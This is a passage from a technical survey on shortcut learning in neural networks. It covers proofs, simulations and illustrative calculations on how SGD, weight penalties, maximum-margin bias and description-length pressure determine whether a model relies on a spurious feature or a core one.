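LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, track a shortcut and a core feature during the training of a network whose weights can move far from their starting values. Each input has d entries of +1 or −1. The core feature is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two entries, so the label is positive when they differ and negative when they match. Neither entry alone gives any information about the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction q of the examples. The remaining entries are random.

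The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Ordinary SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with no penalty and fresh examples at every step. An earlier proof showed that such a network learns XOR from roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers extremely strong shortcuts, for which q shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, and requires a wide enough network, small starting weights and large batches. After about log(d)/η steps, which would be enough to learn XOR alone, the network is right on almost every input where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost every input where it disagrees.

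The proof divides training into three phases:

- In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
- The shortcut weight then grows by a roughly constant proportion at each step. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, since it correlates with the label on its own. By the end of this phase the shortcut determines almost every prediction.
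- In the last and longest phase, the margins settle near +γ where the shortcut is right and −γ where it is wrong, with γ close to the average squared shortcut weight. The growth of the XOR weights becomes exponentially small as γ increases.

Gradient starvation causes part of this suppression, because most examples now have large margins. The rest resembles the cancellation in Shah and colleagues' proof. A unit gets a net push toward XOR only from examples where its XOR weights determine whether it fires, and a large shortcut weight makes such examples rare.

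The condition on q describes what happens as d grows, so it doesn't give a threshold for a particular dataset. In one simulated run with 100 entries and exceptions in 10 percent of the examples, the shortcut still dominated and the XOR weights stayed heavily suppressed.

With a fixed share of exceptions, however, the shortcut weight cannot keep growing. The pushes from the majority fade as their margins rise, while the exceptions push back at nearly full strength. The two balance at

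$$\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which is about 2.2 when q is 10 percent and 4.6 when it is 1 percent. The suppression then stops getting worse, and the XOR weights can catch up. For an idealized single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that these weights grow at a rate of 2q(1 − q)γ*. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it takes about 4.5 times as long to overtake the shortcut when q is 1 percent as when it is 10 percent.

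Simulations with larger q support this account. The shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units learned XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, with some units specialized in XOR and others still specialized in the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary and leave a full proof as an open problem.

The fresh examples make this outcome more favourable than it would be with a fixed training set. A network that never sees the same example twice can't reduce its loss by memorizing exceptions, so it has to learn XOR to get them right.

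### Dependence on a few directions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias by how much of the input a trained network uses. The test splits each input into its projection onto a few directions and the remainder. The network shows the bias if its output hardly changes when the remainder comes from a different example, even though another network could classify well from the remainder alone. This definition does not require naming the features in advance.

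They prove that the bias occurs in an infinitely wide network when the inputs are independent of one another within each class. Only one input, the linear one, can separate the classes with a single threshold, but at least one more complex input separates them perfectly with several. The starting weights put the network in the rich regime, where its weights change enough to learn new features. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear input, however many complex inputs there are. The proof relies on an earlier result that such training converges to a maximum-margin solution.

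The theorem also assumes that the simple feature separates the classes by a wider gap, at least 2 in the linear input compared with at most 1 in each complex input. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, state that their result holds even when the gap in the linear input is much smaller than the gap in the slab. A network can therefore favor the simple feature early in training without the wider gap that Morwani and colleagues assume for the endpoint.

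Morwani and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small network with 100 hidden units on its 2,048 outputs. On Waterbirds, three directions in this 2,048-dimensional space accounted for most predictions. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another image lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 91.5 percent, while replacing the values along them lowered it to 62.5 percent. Chance accuracy is above 50 percent because Waterbirds contains more landbirds than waterbirds. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ten directions were enough to keep accuracy at 75.9 percent, compared with 79.5 percent originally.

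Replacing the other directions changed the outputs on Waterbirds by about a quarter of their size, so those directions still had some influence. The test shows that the network left useful information unused, because a second network trained without the three main directions was also accurate. It doesn't show whether those three directions represent the bird, the background or a mixture, so a low-dimensional network may not be using a shortcut.

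In these networks, the effective rank of the first layer, a measure of how many directions its weights use, fell sharply toward the end of training. In the lazy regime the effective rank stayed high, but six directions were enough to preserve nearly all the accuracy on Waterbirds.

### Learned later or never learned

The proofs and simulations cover different stretches of training, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about the complex feature.

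| Setting | Stage of training | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linear input and 3-slab, hinge loss | Until the loss is nearly zero | Barely learned before the gradient runs out |
| Gradient starvation in the lazy regime | Optimum with an L2 penalty | Weaker response, not necessarily zero |
| XOR with a vanishing share of exceptions | About log(d)/η steps | Not learned in that time |
| XOR with a fixed share of exceptions | Later training, in simulations and an idealized unit | Learned later, with the shortcut retained |
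| Perfect linear input in the rich regime | Limit of training, if it converges | Never learned |

Only the last setting has a proof that the network never learns the complex feature, and that proof requires a simple feature with no exceptions. The XOR theorem doesn't cover what happens after its time limit. Exceptions to the simple feature leave errors for the network to keep learning from, but training may end, or the network may memorize the exceptions, before it learns the core feature.

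When the bias comes from the order in which features are learned, a penalty that favours different final weights may not remove it. In Shah and colleagues' setting, a step size of 0.1 brings the margins close to 1 in about 40 steps. Adding an L2 penalty with λ = 0.01 would shrink each weight by 0.2 percent per step, or about 8 percent over those 40 steps. The linear weight would grow slightly more slowly, but the slab weight would get no new gradient. With longer training, the penalty would shrink the linear weight until the hinge loss pushed it back up. The gradient contributions to the slab weight would still cancel as long as each unit was active on all the positive examples or none of them. Even if a solution using both features had smaller weights, training might never find it.

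A penalty could matter more under the logistic loss, where small gradients keep acting for a long time. If it held the margins at 2 instead of 5, each example's gradient on the complex feature would be about 18 times as large, which would reduce starvation. But the penalty would also shrink the complex feature's weights at every step. In the XOR model, those weights start small and grow in proportion to their size. If the penalty shrank them faster than the gradient increased them, the network would never learn a core feature that it would have learned late without the penalty.

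## What theory predicts when the penalty on weights grows

The networks in the preceding proofs are too complicated to solve exactly at every strength of penalty. Linear regression can't represent a slab or an XOR, because its output is a weighted sum of the inputs, but a formula gives its best weights for any λ. Bombari and Mondelli used this formula to calculate how strongly a model relies on a shortcut as λ grows. The model's 2d inputs are the d numbers in a core feature x and the d numbers in a spurious feature y, which is correlated with x. The label g is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus random noise.

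To measure reliance on y, they replace the core feature of an input with an independent one, x̃, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

$$\mathcal{C}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\hat\theta,[\tilde x,y]),\,g\big).$$

For a photograph of a boat on blue water, this means pasting the object from another photograph over the boat and checking whether the output still leans toward "boat", which only the water could cause. C is zero for a model that ignores y. C is in the units of the output, so halving all the model's weights also halves C.

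### Reliance rises from zero and later falls

Without a penalty, and with more training examples than inputs, the best weights are

$$\hat\theta=\theta^*+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon,$$

where θ* contains the weights that generated the labels, Z the training inputs and ε the label noise. The true weights on y are all zero, and the error from the noise averages out to zero. C is therefore zero on average, however closely the two features are correlated, as long as neither determines the other exactly. A single training set can still give a small positive or negative C, which shrinks as the data grow.

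A penalty on squared weights favors spreading weight across correlated inputs. If two inputs were identical, a weight of 1 on one of them would give a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each would give the same output with a penalty of 0.5. Similarly, if a shortcut closely tracks the core feature, moving some weight from the core feature to the shortcut reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy on the training data.

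Bombari and Mondelli prove that when d and the number of examples n are both large, C is very close to

$$\mathcal{C}^{\Sigma}(\lambda)=\theta^{*\top}\Sigma(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}P_y\Sigma\theta^*.$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs, and P_y keeps the entries that belong to the shortcut. The effective penalty τ rises with λ and also depends on the amount of data. If n exceeds 2d, τ is at most λ/(1 − 2d/n). For instance, with 2d = 800 inputs and n = 2,000 examples, τ is at most 1.67λ. With unlimited data, it equals λ.

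At small τ, C grows at most in proportion to τ. This bound is looser if y varies a great deal along its most variable direction, which is the sense in which a feature is simple here. It is tighter if y still varies considerably among inputs with the same x, because then the shortcut y is a poor substitute for the core feature x. At large τ, C falls at least as fast as 1/τ, because the penalty shrinks all the weights and therefore the output.

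### Tuning λ on test loss

People usually choose λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli show that this procedure tends to select a model that relies on the shortcut. If n exceeds 2d, the test loss at first falls as λ rises from zero, and beyond some value it only rises. If the numbers in the core feature are also uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, C increases with λ up to a value λ_C. With enough data, the λ that minimizes test loss lies between zero and λ_C, where C is positive and still rising.

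The shortcut is useful on test data where the background and the core feature are still correlated. Noisy labels make the estimates of the core weights less certain, and a background that usually accompanies boats supplies some of the missing information. When the two features are independent at test time, relying on the background adds error.

The result gives the sign of C at the best λ but not its size. The initial fall in test loss is proportional to the variance of the label noise divided by n. With clean labels or a very large dataset, the best λ would be close to zero, and C would be small.

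The "enough data" condition is also strict. For the Gaussian data in the paper's experiments, the formula requires about 230,000 examples, but the experiments use 2,000 by default. The condition also fails for ordinary images, because it depends on the variance of the least variable direction in the data. In MNIST, that variance is zero because some border pixels are black in every picture. The pattern still appears in the experiments, so the condition is sufficient but evidently much stronger than necessary.

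In the Gaussian experiments, test loss is still falling while C rises over a range around λ = 0.1. C peaks at a λ of about 1 in those experiments and about 10 on the two-digit Color-MNIST. Colour matched the digit in either 93 or 98 percent of the Color-MNIST training images, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting descriptions is correct. In the test images, colour was independent of the digit.

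Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, varied the shortcut and kept λ at 1. They used 10,000 pictures of boats and trucks, treating the middle 22 by 22 pixels as the core feature and the border as the shortcut. Adding random noise to the border made it less dominated by a few directions. C and the loss on pictures with swapped borders fell, while the ordinary test loss rose. This agrees with the theory, but noise also makes the border a worse predictor of the label, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the shortcut's simplicity from the effect of how well it predicts the label. The border of a boat picture may also contain part of the boat.

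### Why a wide model relies on the shortcut even at λ = 0

Bombari and Mondelli then trained a two-layer network on both image datasets. At high λ, C fell as it had in linear regression. But with almost no penalty, C stayed well above zero, which contradicts the linear result.

They explain the difference with a random-features model, a network whose first layer has fixed random weights V and whose output weights θ alone change in training:

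$$f(z)=\phi(Vz)^\top\theta.$$

The activation function φ is applied to each of p hidden units. If p is much larger than n, the model gives nearly the same output on a new input as a linear regression with penalty

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda,$$

where μ₁ measures the linear part of φ and μ̃² the nonlinear part. The first term remains when λ is zero, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty that nobody added.

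This hidden penalty comes from memorization. The nonlinear parts of the hidden units take nearly unrelated values on different training examples, so the model can use them to fit one example's label while barely changing its output on others. This leaves less for the linear part to fit, so its weights end up smaller, as they would under an explicit penalty.

With 400 numbers in each feature and 2,000 examples, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh activation function and about 0.005 for a function much closer to linear. When there was no explicit penalty (λ = 0), C was clearly positive with tanh and close to zero with the other function, as the theorem predicts. The first term also shrinks as the number of examples n grows, so more data should reduce the reliance on the shortcut. An explicit penalty adds to the hidden one, so a wide model starts partway along the curve that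 linear regression follows from zero penalty.

### A two-feature example

C eventually falls as the penalty grows, which might suggest that a very heavy penalty cures shortcut learning. The following illustrative arithmetic shows why it doesn't. The label equals a single core input x with variance 1. The shortcut y is also a single number, with standard deviation s = 2 and correlation ρ = 0.8 with x. For an effective penalty τ, the best weights have the ratio

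$$\frac{w_{\text{short}}}{w_{\text{core}}}=\frac{\tau\rho s}{s^2(1-\rho^2)+\tau}.$$

The last column of the table gives the share of predictions with the correct sign when x and y become independent, assuming Gaussian inputs.

| τ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Ratio | C | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 93% |
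| 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 61% |

C, which measures the model's absolute reliance on the shortcut, peaks at τ = 1.2 and then declines. It halves between τ = 1 and τ = 10, yet the model gets worse at telling positive labels from negative ones. The penalty shrinks both weights, but it shrinks the core weight by a larger factor. Classification depends only on the sign of the output, which would stay the same if every weight shrank by the same factor. The model can therefore make more classification errors as its reliance on the shortcut relative to the core feature rises, even while C falls.

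When the features conflict, with x = 1 and y = −2, each lies one standard deviation from its mean. The output is then the core weight minus twice the shortcut weight, which becomes negative when the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight exceeds one half, near τ = 0.65. C is still rising at that point, so its later decline can't be a sign that the model has recovered.

If s is 0.5 instead of 2, the corresponding conflicting input has y = −0.5, and the output never changes sign. As τ grows, the ratio approaches ρs, and the shortcut's contribution relative to that of the core feature approaches ρs². The output can change sign only if ρs² is above 1, and it is 3.2 when s is 2 and 0.2 when s is 0.5. Rescaling both features to variance 1 would prevent the sign change in this example, because ρs² would then equal ρ, and a correlation can't exceed 1. But in a photograph, nobody knows in advance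 which combinations of pixels make up the shortcut.

Bombari and Mondelli show that the loss on data where the features are independent must rise with C, but their bound assumes that the output has variance 1. If the outputs in the example are rescaled to variance 1, C becomes 0.16, 0.64 and 0.75 for the three penalties and no longer declines. Classification experiments should therefore report accuracy on conflicting examples, or rescale the outputs before comparing values of C.

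The limit ρs follows from a general property of ridge regression. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) notes that a very heavy penalty turns the weights toward the direction of covariance with the target, rather than simply toward whatever varies most. A large shortcut unrelated to the label therefore gets no weight in this limit. In the example, the covariances of x and y with the label are 1 and 1.6, so the ratio of y's weight to x's approaches 1.6.

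*Pretty Linear Liars* also describes a case where the penalty helps probes, which are linear models that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to locate a piece of information. Some directions in that activity vary very little but have a small covariance with the target, perhaps by chance in the sample. Unpenalized regression divides this covariance by the direction's variance, which can produce an enormous weight. Ridge adds λ to the divisor, which keeps the weight small. Bombari and Mondelli exclude such cases by assuming that every direction has a substantial variance. Together, the two results suggest that a penalty suppresses faint, accidental shortcuts and strengthens the relative influence of prominent ones.

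### Classification without a penalty

Suppose that, in a classification problem with λ = 0, some weighted sum of the inputs separates the two classes perfectly. Doubling all its weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss. The weights keep growing during training, and only their direction can converge.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved what happens when an L2 penalty becomes vanishingly small. The direction of the best weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution,

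$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{for every example } i,$$

where x_i now stands for all the inputs of example i and y_i for its label. Their proof covers the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, all of which fall quickly enough as the margin grows.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that plain gradient descent leads to the same solution with no penalty at all. After t steps, the weights are

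$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t, if it grows at all. Because an example's gradient fades as its margin grows, as in gradient starvation, the examples closest to the boundary come to supply nearly the whole gradient, and the weights end up as a combination of those examples. The starting weights eventually stop mattering.

Convergence is very slow because log t only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. The remainder can therefore affect the direction long after the training loss looks negligible. Soudry and colleagues note that other optimizers, such as Adam, can reach different solutions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum-margin solution to the smallest-weight solution in regression problems with many perfect fits. In both cases, training selects one of infinitely many solutions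 without an explicit penalty.

In an experiment on separable data, there is therefore still pressure toward small weights even without weight decay. The same theorem implies that changing how much each group counts doesn't change the eventual solution, since the constraints above stay the same.

### Why the maximum-margin solution can use an unnecessary shortcut

Small weights need not favour a shortcut when the core feature alone separates the classes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case where they don't. Each example has only two features, a core feature equal to the label, +1 or −1, and a shortcut equal to +B or −B, whose sign usually matches the label. To give both the agreeing and the conflicting examples a margin of at least 1, the core weight must be at least 1 plus B times the size of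 the shortcut weight. Any use of the shortcut therefore requires a larger core weight, so the maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut, even if the shortcut matches the label 99 percent of the time.

With real core features, unlike this one, some examples are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and found that the weights had to grow as they added training examples. They suspect this happens because a larger sample contains more of the rare, difficult cases. The examples where the shortcut fails form a small sample, so the core feature can separate them with much smaller weights than it needs for the whole dataset.

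A small calculation, again only illustrative, shows how this leads to reliance on the shortcut. Suppose that the core value is 0.5 times the label when the shortcut agrees and 2 times the label when it conflicts, and that the shortcut is +1 or −1. With weights a on the core feature and b on the shortcut, the constraints are

$$0.5a+b\ge1,\qquad 2a-b\ge1.$$

Using the core feature alone requires a = 2, so the squared weights sum to 4. The maximum-margin solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, whose squares sum to 1. It classifies the training data perfectly, but it misclassifies a new example with a core value of 0.5 and a conflicting shortcut, because the output is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The core-only solution would classify that example correctly.

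Nagarajan and colleagues turn this argument into bounds. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. For a shortcut of +1 or −1, the weight on it satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{short}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If r is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6. If r is close to 1, the weight must be close to zero or negative. The lower bound guarantees a positive weight only when r is below one quarter, so the theorem does not establish how large the weight is in many intermediate cases.

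They checked the prediction with digits from 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. As they strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the label in training, accuracy fell steadily on test data where the two always conflicted. They also added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, with the colour correlated with the class only in training. A standard image network's test accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points, which they attribute to the same imbalance in weight sizes.

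The model can also use noise to fit the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 300 inputs. One input equalled the label, another was a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90 percent of the time, and the rest were random. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 training examples, the model classified all of them correctly but scored below 40 percent on data where the shortcut was wrong 90 percent of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and the random inputs to fit the exceptions.

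Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies on the shortcut if few training examples contradict it, the shortcut is large and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even if the model has no more weights than training examples. In their experiments, an L2 penalty didn't remove this reliance. They propose margin control instead, which changes the loss to make margins more equal.

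### From a vanishing penalty to a heavy one

The maximum-margin theorem describes only the limit where λ goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues point out that a penalty of fixed strength generally gives a different solution. In the opposite limit, a very heavy penalty keeps all outputs near zero, where every example has the same influence on the gradient of the logistic loss. The weights then point along the average of label times input, which is the counterpart of the covariance direction in ridge regression.

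In the four-point task, with a shortcut that is right with probability p, this average is 1 for the core feature and (2p − 1)B for the shortcut. A conflicting example gets an output with the sign of

$$1-(2p-1)B^2.$$

The correlation between shortcut and label is 2p − 1, and the shortcut's standard deviation is about B if the classes are balanced. As in the ridge example, ρs² must therefore exceed 1 for the model to misclassify the conflicting examples. With p = 0.95 and B = 2, the shortcut contributes 3.6 times as much as the core feature. The model doesn't use the shortcut at all as λ approaches zero, but it misclassifies every conflicting example when λ is large enough.

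Heavy regularization can also increase reliance on the shortcut in a solution that already uses it. In the calculation with core values of 0.5 and 2, the maximum-margin solution has a shortcut weight 0.75 times the core weight. If 5 percent of the examples are exceptions, this ratio approaches 1.57 under a heavy penalty. Reliance may not rise steadily between these two limits, and no general theorem covers the whole range.

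Stopping early has an effect similar to that of a penalty, because it also keeps the weights from reaching the maximum-margin direction. Nagarajan and colleagues found that in the four-point task, gradient descent kept using the shortcut for a very long time, although its eventual solution ignores it. Early in training, every example pushes about equally, so the shortcut weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. Under the exponential loss, the pushes from agreeing and conflicting examples balance once the shortcut contributes

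$$\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to the output, or about 1.5 when p is 0.95. After that, only the growth of the core weight reduces the relative reliance, and that weight grows like log t. Their theorem establishes the same logarithmic rate for a broader class of tasks, with slower convergence for stronger correlations.

One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks by using two versions of each image, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that conflicted with it. The agreeing versions were then duplicated until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new constraint, so it leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Yet networks trained on the duplicated data were more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, on both digits and CIFAR-10. Longer training slowly corrects this, but a penalty that stops the weights from growing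 would also stop the correction.

### Networks that learn their own features

All the calculations with an explicit λ assume a linear model or fixed features. Bombari and Mondelli's main theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, although they show that it holds for a wider class of well-behaved distributions under extra conditions. Their random-features result allows more general data, but at the widths and sample sizes it covers, the nonlinear part of the model contributes almost nothing to outputs on new inputs. The result can explain why a wide network relies on a prominent linear shortcut, but not why one fails to learn a slab or an XOR.

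How strongly a feature varies in the input is also a narrow measure of simplicity. A network that learns its own features can amplify a faint core feature in its early layers, and the penalty then depends on the weights needed across all layers. The condition ρs² > 1 applies to the inputs of a linear model, so the pixels alone are not enough to evaluate it for such a network.

*Position* (2026) cites a proof that extends the maximum-margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It also cites experiments on MNIST and CIFAR in which margins, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. But growing margins don't guarantee that training reaches the largest possible margin. Shah and colleagues' networks did not reach it, evidently because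 the order in which they learned the features mattered more than the size of the final weights.

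## What theory predicts when a model is charged for its description length

Unlike the linear theory of weight penalties, a theory based on description length can cover features of any shape, including slabs and XORs. Marty and colleagues use such a theory to predict which feature a network will rely on at each training set size. Their formula also implies that stronger simplicity pressure can favour either the shortcut or the core feature, depending on how much data there is.

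### Two-part coding

Suppose Alice has the labels of N examples and wants to send them to Bob, who has only the inputs. In two-part coding, she first sends a model and then the bits that Bob needs to correct its predictions. If the model takes K bits to describe, the expected total is

$$T=K+Ne,$$

where e is the model's excess cost per example. This is the average of −log₂ p(y|x), minus the bits that even the best possible predictor would need because the labels are partly random. That unavoidable part is the same for every model, so leaving it out doesn't change which total is lowest. Alice pays for the model once but pays the excess on every example.

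The core feature usually has the larger K and the smaller e. Its total falls below that of the shortcut when N exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{K_{\mathrm{core}}-K_{\mathrm{short}}}{e_{\mathrm{short}}-e_{\mathrm{core}}}.$$

In Waterbirds, for instance, the background predicts the wrong label for 5 percent of the 4,795 training images. Correcting these errors takes at most 0.29 bits per training image, or about 1,370 bits in total. By this theory, a learner should switch from the background to the bird only if a rule based on the bird takes fewer than 1,370 additional bits to describe. That is about 170 bytes, which is very little for a rule that recognizes birds from pixels.

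Earlier training on other data can reduce the number of additional bits a model needs to encode a complex feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains many of these bits, so it can switch to the complex feature with fewer examples. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested a similar idea in language models. They proposed that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be decoded after pretraining and how much evidence the later training data provide for it.

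A third kind of model complicates the picture. It reads details that reveal where each example came from and uses them to predict labels that the core feature gets wrong. It is the best predictor as long as the sources stay the same, but it fails when they change. The following numbers are illustrative:

| Model | Bits for the model | Excess bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 |
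| Core feature | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Environment-reading | 12,000 | 0 |

The core feature overtakes the shortcut at 1,900/0.28, or about 6,800 examples. The environment-reading model overtakes the core feature at 10,000/0.02, or 500,000 examples. More data therefore makes the learner more robust up to a point and then less robust.

### A higher charge has the same effect as less data

Simplicity pressure enters the formula as a multiplier β on the cost of the model:

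$$T_\beta=\beta K+Ne=\beta\left(K+\frac{N}{\beta}e\right).$$

The factor β outside the brackets doesn't affect the ranking, so multiplying the model's description length by β selects the same model as dividing the number of examples by β. This is an inference from Marty and colleagues' formula, not a result of their experiments. An earlier paper, *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (Achille, Paolini and colleagues, 2019), uses the weighted objective to trace how far a dataset's loss can fall as the model becomes more complex.

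For the three models above, the totals are:

| Examples | β | Shortcut | Core feature | Environment-reading | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,100 | 2,200 | 12,000 | Core feature |
| 10,000 | 3 | 3,300 | 6,200 | 36,000 | Shortcut |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 300,100 | 22,000 | 12,000 | Environment-reading |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 300,300 | 26,000 | 36,000 | Core feature |

Tripling the penalty on description length, β, replaces a robust model with the shortcut when there are 10,000 examples, but replaces a fragile model with a robust one when there are a million. With a million examples, the model uses the core feature for β between 2 and about 147, and the shortcut above that.

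Some problems have no such safe range. If the environment-reading model took only 2,100 bits to describe, the learner would switch directly from the shortcut to that model at about 6,700 examples, and the core feature would never have the lowest total. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (Kolpakov, 2025) describes this geometrically. Each model's penalized loss is a straight line when plotted against the strength of the penalty, and the learner selects the model whose line is lowest at a given strength. A model whose line always lies above another is never selected.

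### Memorization when the charge is low

The equivalence between β and the amount of data fails when β is below 1, because memorizing labels then reduces the loss by more than it increases the penalty on description length. Achille and colleagues point out that once a model has captured all the shared structure in a dataset, it can reduce the loss further only by storing the labels it still can't predict, and each bit saved on the labels adds about one bit to the model. Storing a label therefore adds about three times as much to the penalty as it removes from the loss when β = 3, but only about half as much when β = 0.5.

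With 5,000 examples, the three-model formula selects the shortcut at β = 1 and the core feature at β = 0.5. But if the learner can also store exceptions, the choice with the lowest total at β = 0.5 is the shortcut plus a list of its exceptions, at 800 bits, compared with 1,050 for the core feature plus its own exceptions. In general, a learner that can store exceptions selects the same feature at every β below 1 as it does at β = 1 and memorizes the exceptions, so lowering β would not make it choose a core feature that loses at β = 1. Shah and colleagues' networks behaved similarly on their noisy data.

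### How the charge should grow with the data

The best β depends on N, so no fixed value suits every dataset. Two pieces of statistical theory imply different ways to adjust β.

In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) study the worst-case error of a two-part code as the data grow without limit. At β = 1, the code can overfit badly. If the best simple predictor is wrong 10 percent of the time, their formula gives a worst-case error of about 28 percent. The error is guaranteed to approach that of the best simple predictor if β grows with the number of examples N but more slowly than N, for example in proportion to √N. A β above about 10N can leave the learner no better than chance.

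Their result concerns new data from the same distribution, where the environment-reading model is the best of the three. If β were set to √N in the example, the learner would keep the shortcut until about 46 million examples and reach the environment-reading model only after about 250 billion. A description-length penalty that suits ordinary generalization can therefore greatly prolong reliance on a shortcut.

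Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the opposite worry, that with enough data a learner will adopt needless complexity to fit small flaws in the data. They give the example of data from two groups whose shapes are slightly lopsided. A standard method that assumes symmetric bell curves adds more and more groups as the sample grows. Their remedy reduces the weight of the data, which in their coin-tossing example replaces the sample size N with

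$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{1/N+1/\alpha}.$$

This effective sample size never exceeds α, however much data arrives. In the two-part code, this corresponds to β = 1 + N/α, so the charge eventually grows in proportion to N. With α = 100,000, the three-model learner would use the core feature at 10,000 examples and at a million, and would never switch to the environment-reading model. But the cap works only if α lies between 6,800 and 500,000. Choosing α requires knowing roughly how many bits each model takes to describe, or how much of the pattern in the training data to distrust.

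### When both features fit equally well

If the shortcut and the core feature have the same excess cost, the data term cancels and the simpler model is preferred by β(K_core − K_short) bits. Any positive β is enough to select it, and neither a larger β, which only increases the margin, nor more data changes the choice. Kolpakov notes that, at any positive penalty, a more complex model is preferred only if it fits strictly better.

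Shah and colleagues' penalty test on clean blocks comes close to this case. A proxy objective that agreed with the intended one on every training example would also be an example of it.

Only examples on which the features disagree can change which one the learner uses, and the weight β on description length determines how many are required for the learner to switch from the shortcut to the core feature. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the core feature predicts every label correctly but takes 1,900 more bits to describe than the shortcut. At β = 1, the learner switches once about 290 examples contradict the shortcut. At β = 3, it switches at about 1,350. The number more than triples because each exception takes fewer bits to record as exceptions become more common.

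### Measuring description length through learning

Marty and colleagues estimate a neural network's description length with prequential coding, because nobody knows how to find its shortest description. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the network, its starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train on that label, and she sends the next one using the improved network. They repeat this for the remaining labels, and the better the network predicts each one, the fewer bits Alice has to send. Bob can then train the same final network as Alice without being sent its weights.

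Some of the bits would have been necessary even if Bob had started with the final network. Marty and colleagues subtract these and attribute the rest to the model:

$$K\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log_2 p_i(y_i\mid x_i)+\log_2 p_N(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

Here p_i is the network trained on the labels before the i-th, and p_N is the final network. If the number of bits needed to encode a new label falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over 1,000 examples and then levels off, the estimate is 450 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

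Retraining a network after every label would take far too long, so researchers retrain only at a limited number of training set sizes and send the labels between one size and the next as a block. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used prequential coding to compress the labels of the MNIST digits to 4.1 kilobits, about 2 percent of their uncompressed length.

The subtraction is harder to justify than the total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same method but calls it a crude estimate without a rigorous basis. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* later proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly. A network that uses only a noisy feature doesn't meet this condition unless it memorizes the exceptions. Even where the bound holds, the feature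 with the higher bound may not have the longer description.

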